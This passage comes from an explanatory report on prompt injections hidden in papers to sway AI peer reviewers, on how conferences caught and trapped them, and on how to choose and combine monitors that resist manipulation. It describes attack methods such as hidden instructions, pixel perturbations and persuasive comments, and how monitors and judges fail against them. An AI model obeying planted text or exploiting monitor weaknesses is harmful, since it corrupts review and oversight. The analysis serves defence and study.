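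The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected that defence. In a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* page on 11 July 2025, the organisers called it scientific misconduct to hide an instruction meant to obtain a favourable review. ICML had forbidden reviewers to use LLMs to write reviews that year, but the organisers compared an author who hides such an instruction to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer forbidden to take one. They had found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They let these papers stand because the conference was about a week away, but reported the authors to ICML's board. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* rules, organisers can now reject a paper for an ethics violation and give violators' names to other conferences or journals that ask. Another major conference, ICLR, classed hidden instructions as misconduct for 2026.

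These cases show that authors try to manipulate AI reviewers, but not how often they succeed. The reports don't establish whether any hidden instruction changed a decision, or whether a chatbot ever read the papers. ICML described cases only among accepted papers, so we can't tell from its statement whether papers with hidden instructions did better than others. The total number of attempts is unknown, which is why the blog post called on conferences to scan all their submissions.

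As in other cases from real use, failed attempts mostly go unreported. The known manuscripts were found because they were public and their hidden text was crude enough to find. Better-hidden instructions could have gone unnoticed whether or not they worked. Nobody knows which models read these papers, so the cases can't show whether more capable reviewers are harder to manipulate.

There is less public evidence from other fields. In hiring, for example, reporters can't search the applications an employer receives, as they can with preprints. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, calls hiding prompts in papers an obvious extension of hiding instructions in résumés to trick LLMs that sort job applications, but doesn't document a résumé case.

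### Hidden text as a trap for reviewers

Conferences have since used the same technique. ICML 2026 banned LLM use for some reviewers, all of whom had agreed to the ban. The organisers then hid an instruction in every submitted paper that told an LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion.

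Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this caught 795 reviews (about 1% of the total) by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. A person checked every flagged review. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because each paper's designated reviewer had broken the rule.

The 795 reviews are strong evidence that hidden instructions work on AI reviewers in real use. But the instruction asked for two harmless phrases, and a model might be more likely to resist a request for a higher score. The success rate is also unknown, because nobody knows how many reviewers used an LLM. Some who did may have removed the hidden text or edited the review, especially since the method was public for almost the entire review period.

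In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. The trap depends on this weakness, so training models to ignore hidden text would make AI reviewers harder for authors to manipulate but also harder for conferences to catch.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, set a similar trap in 2026. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the hidden text. He withdrew the accusation after finding hidden text in a second paper. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but Auer thinks others may have rejected papers for the same reason.

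### Experiments on AI reviewers

In experiments from 2025, hidden instructions sometimes seemed to do little because the AI reviewers were already generous. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple instructions could raise acceptance to 100%, but many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested two papers with an instruction like those found on arXiv. The model gave them average ratings of 8 and 8.3 without it, so the test couldn't show that the instruction worked. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), an instruction raised the average rating of 1,441 papers by only about 0.35, to 7.21. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a much larger increase, from 5.34 to 7.99, but reports that hidden instructions had no effect when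 the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Li, Xiong and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without an injection. They had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, with and without one hidden instruction at the start. The table combines the results from the three conferences.

| Model | Release | Papers first scored below 8 (approximate) | Share of these whose score rose |
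|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 470 | 68% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 425 | 45% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 745 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 895 | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 840 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 260 | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 260 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 270 | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 695 | 10% |
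| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 205 | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 135 | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 38 | 87% |

OpenAI's small models became much harder to manipulate with each release, while Google's didn't improve over almost a year. The developer therefore mattered more than the release date. Size doesn't explain the differences well either. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than its mini version, and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, did about as well as GPT-5.4. However, the much larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one, although it was older. Differences in training against injections could explain this pattern, but the experiment didn't test that.

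The result also depended heavily on which papers the models reviewed. The instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's score for 92% of the low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025, even though both used the same rating scale. Each model also had its own set of low-scoring papers, so the table doesn't compare the models on the same papers.

Li, Xiong and colleagues report how often scores rose but not how often they fell, so some of the 10% for GPT-5.4 may be ordinary variation in scores. But an author who tried several wordings and positions might succeed more often than these rates suggest. On Gemini 3 Flash, placing the instruction at the end of the paper raised the success rate to 91%, and the most effective wording worked almost every time. The other models were tested with only one wording in one position.

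Another experiment seems to show the opposite trend. Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, used 1,136 papers, eight models and 12 instructions, and counted an attempt as successful if the overall score rose by at least one point out of ten. Attempts succeeded most often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (80%) and least often against an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (46%). They conclude that stronger models are often easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better.

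The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The distilled model produced a usable review only about 62% of the time. If the missing reviews counted as failed attacks, its success rate among usable reviews would be about 74%, within the other models' range of 64% to 80%. GPT-4.1 was slightly harder to manipulate than the older GPT-4o. Sonnet's scores did move the most, with the sum of its eight scores rising by an average of 14 points out of a possible 80, compared with 4 to 10 points for the others.

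It is also unclear how the attack reached the models. Under the paper's threat model, an author can't change the reviewer's prompt, but the paper's formula for the attack adds the instruction to that prompt. If the experiment used that formula, the models may have followed the instruction because it seemed to come from the person who asked for the review. This might help explain why Sonnet 4.5 did so badly when Haiku 4.5, from the same generation, did so well in the other experiment. The two experiments also used different instructions and measures of success.

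AI reviewers can be manipulated through a paper's figures as well as through hidden text. Zhao, Khan and colleagues made tiny changes to the pixels of papers' figures and raised the total scores from three 7-billion-parameter models by 9 to 14 points. This required access to the models' weights, so an author would have to develop the attack on an open model and hope that it would also work on the reviewing model.

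### Detection and review systems

A conference could scan papers for hidden instructions before an AI reviewer reads them. Zhao, Khan and colleagues tried this on 17 real arXiv papers that contained such instructions. GPT-4o caught 11, missing some of the less direct instructions, while a general content-moderation service caught none. A method that splits each paper into pieces and compares them with known attacks caught all 17. In a separate test with attacks planted by the researchers, this method caught about 93% of the attacked papers and flagged no clean ones. An LLM told to look for manipulation flagged every paper in that test, including the clean ones.

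The design of a review system can also limit the damage. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested complete review systems, some of which combine several models. Planted text had only a mild effect on one of them, possibly because the model that writes its final review never sees that text. Another system's own scores barely moved, but they nearly always fall between 4 and 6, which left little room for change. A third had the smallest average change, but the changes varied widely between papers, so large increases for some may have offset large decreases for others.

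### A commercial judge

Attacks on a commercial judge can show whether products share the weaknesses found in research models. Li, Xu and colleagues used their RobustJudge benchmark to test PAI-Judge, an Alibaba Cloud service, through its public interface. Standard attacks had little effect, which suggests that the service has some internal defences. However, a combined attack inflated the scores of answers that deserved close to zero, both on PAI-Judge and on a second version, PAI-Judge-Plus.

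Longer versions of the attack tended to work better, and PAI-Judge-Plus showed some resistance to the shorter ones. The test shows that an author could get past the service's defences, but not how often. Li, Xu and colleagues don't give the size of the underlying model, so the result can't show whether a larger judge would have resisted. They told the PAI-Judge team about the weakness before publishing.

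## Choosing a model to serve as a monitor

A monitor can miss a harmful action because it doesn't recognise the harm, or because something in the text it reads changes its verdict. Greater capability usually helps with the first problem, but the experiments on judges, rankers and AI reviewers show that it doesn't reliably help with the second. Someone choosing a monitor therefore has to test for both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly argues that a monitor's accuracy isn't enough to show whether it will prevent harm.

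### Detection and manipulability

Let d be the share of harmful actions that a monitor flags when nobody is manipulating it, and m the share of those that get past it when somebody is. If every harmful action comes with a manipulation attempt, the monitor catches

d × (1 − m)

Suppose a strong general model detects 90% of harmful actions but can be manipulated 20% of the time. It catches 72% of them (0.90 × 0.80). A weaker model that detects 75% but can be manipulated only 2% of the time catches 73.5%. The stronger model would catch more only if it could be manipulated less than about 18% of the time.

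The result changes if only half of harmful actions involve a manipulation attempt. The stronger monitor then catches 81% of harmful actions and the weaker one 74%. With these numbers, the weaker monitor is better only when more than about 91% of harmful actions involve an attempt. Detection therefore matters most for a monitor that looks for accidents, such as a coding agent deleting the wrong folder, while resistance to manipulation matters more for one that reads text from people who want a particular verdict.

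The value of m also depends on the attacker. Fixed attacks can make it look far too low, as they did for most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

A developer can also run both monitors and act when either one raises an alarm. The stronger monitor misses 28% of harmful actions and the weaker one 26.5%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses about 7.4%. If the stronger monitor also misses everything the weaker one does, the pair misses 26.5%, the same as the weaker monitor alone.

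### How much capability improves detection

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 open models on pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual questions and 0.90 in coding.

This evidence supports strong monitors less than it appears to, because one answer in each pair was the judge's own. A judge that always chose its own answer would also become more accurate as it got better at the task, even if it never checked either answer.

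Small differences between leading models may not matter much when choosing one to monitor agents. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitors for scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goals. Their average detection scores differed by less than 0.02. The comparison left out Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro because they were too expensive. The three models tested are similar in capability, so this result doesn't show how well a much smaller model would detect scheming.

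Giving a monitor better information can help more than choosing a more capable model. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) tested monitors that read an agent's unfinished reasoning and predict whether it will obey a planted instruction. The study scored them by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and estimated the highest possible score at each point in the reasoning. Two weak monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, scored 0.09 to 0.28 below that maximum in all 15 comparisons.

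A "lookahead" monitor instead runs continuations of the agent from that point and judges what it does. It scored higher than the strongest monitor that only reads the reasoning, DeepSeek with thinking on, in 16 of 18 comparisons, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The number of continuations limited its accuracy more than the quality of the judge did. Each continuation needs a separate run of the agent and a call to the judge, while a monitor that only reads the reasoning needs one call.

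Developers can also make the monitored model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that made a model's behaviour easier to predict from its reasoning on three benchmarks. The training didn't use feedback from any monitor, so the model had no particular monitor to learn to evade. A detection rate therefore depends on both the monitor and the model it monitors, and a developer should measure it again when either one changes.

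### Shared errors

A monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the model it watches or as the other monitors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more models' mistakes overlap than their accuracy would predict. Across 130 models, mistakes were more alike among more capable models, even when the comparison included only models from different developers.

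Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's score was still 0.35 to 0.65 for all nine judges. It was weaker for the largest Qwen and Llama judges than for the smallest, so capability reduced this bias but did not remove it.

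Using monitors from different companies may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they tended to be wrong on the same pairs, with an average error correlation of 0.56. Across six leading models, the correlation was about the same between models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07.

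Applying two of these correlations to the illustrative pair of monitors shows how much they matter.

| Correlation between the monitors' misses | Harmful actions caught by at least one |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 93% |
| 0.07 (as for a leading model and a small open one) | 91% |
| 0.56 (as for GPT, Claude and Grok) | 81% |
| Complete overlap | 73.5% |

Hossain and colleagues measured errors on ordinary answers, however, and misses caused by manipulation could overlap more or less than that.

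A weak monitor that makes different errors also raises many false alarms. In this experiment, the leading models were wrong on about 11% of pairs and the small ones on about 34%. With a correlation of 0.07 between their errors, a small model would be right on more than half of a leading model's errors. But the small model would be wrong in about four-fifths of their disagreements, so someone would still have to work out which model was right.

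Adding five small judges to the six leading ones raised majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on the 400 pairs, and from 67.3% to 71.3% on 300 pairs about safety. The three-model panel of GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3% and 68.0%. The eleven-judge panel did better than the three-model panel only on the safety pairs, where it judged about ten more correctly.

### Models that judge their own work

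The cheapest arrangement is for a model to check itself. Chen and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-72B got a maths problem wrong and another model got it right, Qwen still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. Larger models made fewer errors but tended to favour their own wrong answers more strongly.

Some of a judge's apparent preference for its own answers is ordinary bad judgement. A judge that can't solve a problem might prefer any convincing wrong answer, whoever wrote it. To correct for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured the judge's preference for another model's losing answer to the same question and subtracted it from the judge's preference for its own losing answer. After this correction, about half of the earlier results they re-examined were no longer statistically significant.

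The correction reversed the trend with size among Qwen2.5 judges on one set of open-ended questions.

| Judge | Chance of preferring its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

Larger judges chose their own worse answers less often overall, but a larger share of their remaining errors was specific to their own answers. Even that share may not be pure favouritism, because Roytburg and colleagues matched answers only by whether they had lost, so a 32-billion-parameter model's losing answer could be better than its replacement.

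How a developer asks for a verdict can matter more than which model gives it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate an action either in a new conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation where they had just taken it. In one test, the follow-up format made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a planted instruction. In another, it lowered the AUC for telling working code from broken code from 0.99 to between 0.89 and 0.92.

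Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself produce this bias, and letting it reason longer did not consistently reduce it. Having the model review the code in a new conversation avoids the problem and requires almost no extra resources, though it doesn't remove errors that two copies of the same model share. Tests on saved examples written by other models or people tend not to detect the bias.

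### Committees of judges

Some developers have several judges vote. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) tested committees of different models against an attack that evolves its text using a judge's responses. Maloyan's later thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, repeats the paper's committee figures with wider margins of error.

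| Judge or committee | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B alone | 73.8% |
| GPT-4 alone | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 42.9% |
| Three judges | 39.4% |
| Five judges | 26.8% |
| Seven judges | 19.3% |

The thesis describes a reduction of 47 to 55 percentage points for the larger committees compared with Gemma, the most vulnerable judge, but the reduction is only 16 to 24 points compared with Claude alone. A committee of three judges did little better than Claude, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Seven judges use about seven times as much compute as one.

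Voting alone can't explain the attack's low success rate against seven judges. The paper names only five models, and the attack succeeded against them 59% of the time on average. If seven judges each failed independently at that rate, a majority would fail 68% of the time. The thesis suggests that an attack tuned to one judge often fails on the others. Attacks tuned on open models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus 35% of the time. At that rate, a majority of seven independent judges would fail about 20% of the time. An attacker who could tune the text against the whole committee would remove some of this protection.

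The voting rule may also have helped. A committee needed 60% agreement to reach a verdict, so four votes out of seven weren't enough. This makes the seven-judge committee harder to manipulate, but sometimes leaves it without a verdict.

Committees do less to correct ordinary errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

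n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Here ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified the best judge after seeing the results, and it wasn't the same model on every dataset, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse. But even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

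### Small classifiers trained for the task

A small model trained for one job can be a good monitor for a much larger one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, used language models to generate examples of both, and added known and automatically generated jailbreaks. They trained one classifier to read users' messages and another to read the chatbot's answers as they appear.

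Classifiers trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, raised the chatbot's refusal rate on jailbreak attempts held out of training from 14% to over 95%. They also made it refuse an extra 0.38% of real users' requests and increased the computation needed to run it by 23.7%.

The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses a classifier that reads the chatbot's answer together with the request. Attackers had told the chatbot to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, and a classifier that saw only the answer couldn't recognise the harm.

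Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the new one over 226,000. At the old rate, they would have found about four in the new design, so the difference could be chance. Giving a small classifier the whole conversation is still sensible, because some disguised answers can't be understood without the request.

Running this classifier on every exchange cost about 50% more than the old system, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper model in front of it. The cheaper model reads every exchange at a third of the larger classifier's cost and passes on about 10%. Together, the two stages cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as the larger classifier alone, and the first stage accounts for about 77% of that.

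The final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. It used about one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier that reads whole conversations. If that classifier adds about 36% to the cost of running the chatbot, the final system adds about 1%.

In over 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions from the final version. Experts outside the reward programme broke an earlier two-stage version, with considerable effort and automated tools. The classifiers also cover a narrow subject with a written list of forbidden topics, while a monitor for coding agents has no comparable list of every way a program could be harmful.

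### Readings of internal activity

Much of the compute saving came from linear probes, which add almost no computation because they read activations the chatbot has already produced. On saved jailbreaks, Cunningham and colleagues found probes about as robust as small separate classifiers. Combining the two worked better than either alone, apparently because they pick up different signals. A probe may therefore be a better second monitor than another language model, whose errors are more likely to overlap with the first monitor's.

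Probes don't always give an earlier warning than the text does. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, probes that read the first 20% of an agent's reasoning did no better than a baseline that counted words. The two studies differ in what the probe has to detect. A conversation about chemical weapons already contains its subject, while an agent early in its reasoning may not yet have decided whether to obey a planted instruction. These results support using a probe alongside other monitors rather than alone.

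### Layers and false alarms

How a developer combines two monitors matters as much as which two it chooses. Suppose the two example monitors read a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and their errors are independent. The stronger monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and the weaker one wrongly flags 0.5%.

| Rule | Harmful actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger monitor alone | 72 | about 10,000 |
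| Weaker monitor alone | 73 or 74 | about 5,000 |
| Alarm if either flags | 93 | about 15,000 |
| Alarm only if both flag | 53 | about 50 |

Acting on either alarm catches the most harm but gives people the most to review, while requiring both nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half the harm. Anthropic's two-stage system requires both alarms, so its first stage has to flag a lot. Its developers set that stage's threshold low enough to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage, and relied on the second stage to remove the false alarms.

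Querying the same model twice adds a different kind of layer. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) attacked decision models such as Jev with comments that argued for a wrong verdict without adding any facts. The comments reversed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and 47% to 67% of the correct decisions made by five other models. Their defence queries the model again without the outsiders' comments and uses that second verdict. It stopped every attack they replayed and needed at most one extra query.

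Withholding outsiders' text from the model works as a defence only if the software can identify that text and the model can decide without it. A monitor could judge an agent's command without reading the web page that prompted it, but a model that marks essays has to read the essay. A monitor that drops all outside text would also lose any true information in it.

### As capable as the monitored model, or weaker and separate

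The main argument for a monitor at least as capable as the model it watches is that a monitor can't flag harm it doesn't understand. A strong coding agent could introduce a security flaw that a small model would mistake for an ordinary change. Ball and colleagues' theorem on weaker filters supports this in principle by showing that some models can't be guarded by any filter much faster than they are.

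Anthropic's classifiers are evidence that, in practice, a monitor doesn't always need to be as capable as the model it guards. Models trained from Claude Haiku guarded Claude Opus 4, which is far more capable. Attackers could disguise requests and answers, but doing so made Opus perform worse. Its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one disguise and to 49% under another. Since some disguises reduce performance less than others, attackers may be able to find one that impairs Opus less.

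Supporters of weaker, separate monitors can point to shared errors and cost, since a small model can read everything while a large one may have to sample. But small models aren't harder to manipulate just because they are small. The 7-billion-parameter judge learned to reject empty answers through targeted training, and a developer could train a large model the same way. If that training brought a strong monitor's manipulability below the break-even point of 18%, the strong monitor would be the better choice on its own. The newest large judges already ignore planted notes about 99% of the time, although false citations still sway them.

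A developer should also measure how much the candidates' blind spots overlap, by running each pair on the same attacks and counting how often both miss. Two leading models from different companies may share most of their blind spots, while a leading model and a probe on the monitored model's activations may share fewer.

Comparing monitors doesn't take a huge test. If a strong monitor fails on 10 of 100 independent attacks, the 95% confidence interval for m runs from about 5% to 18%, which would barely favour it over the weaker monitor in the example. But the attacks have to adapt to each candidate. If the developer also plans to use the monitor's verdicts as a training reward, exposure matters too, because the model in training may often reach a loophole that people rarely find.
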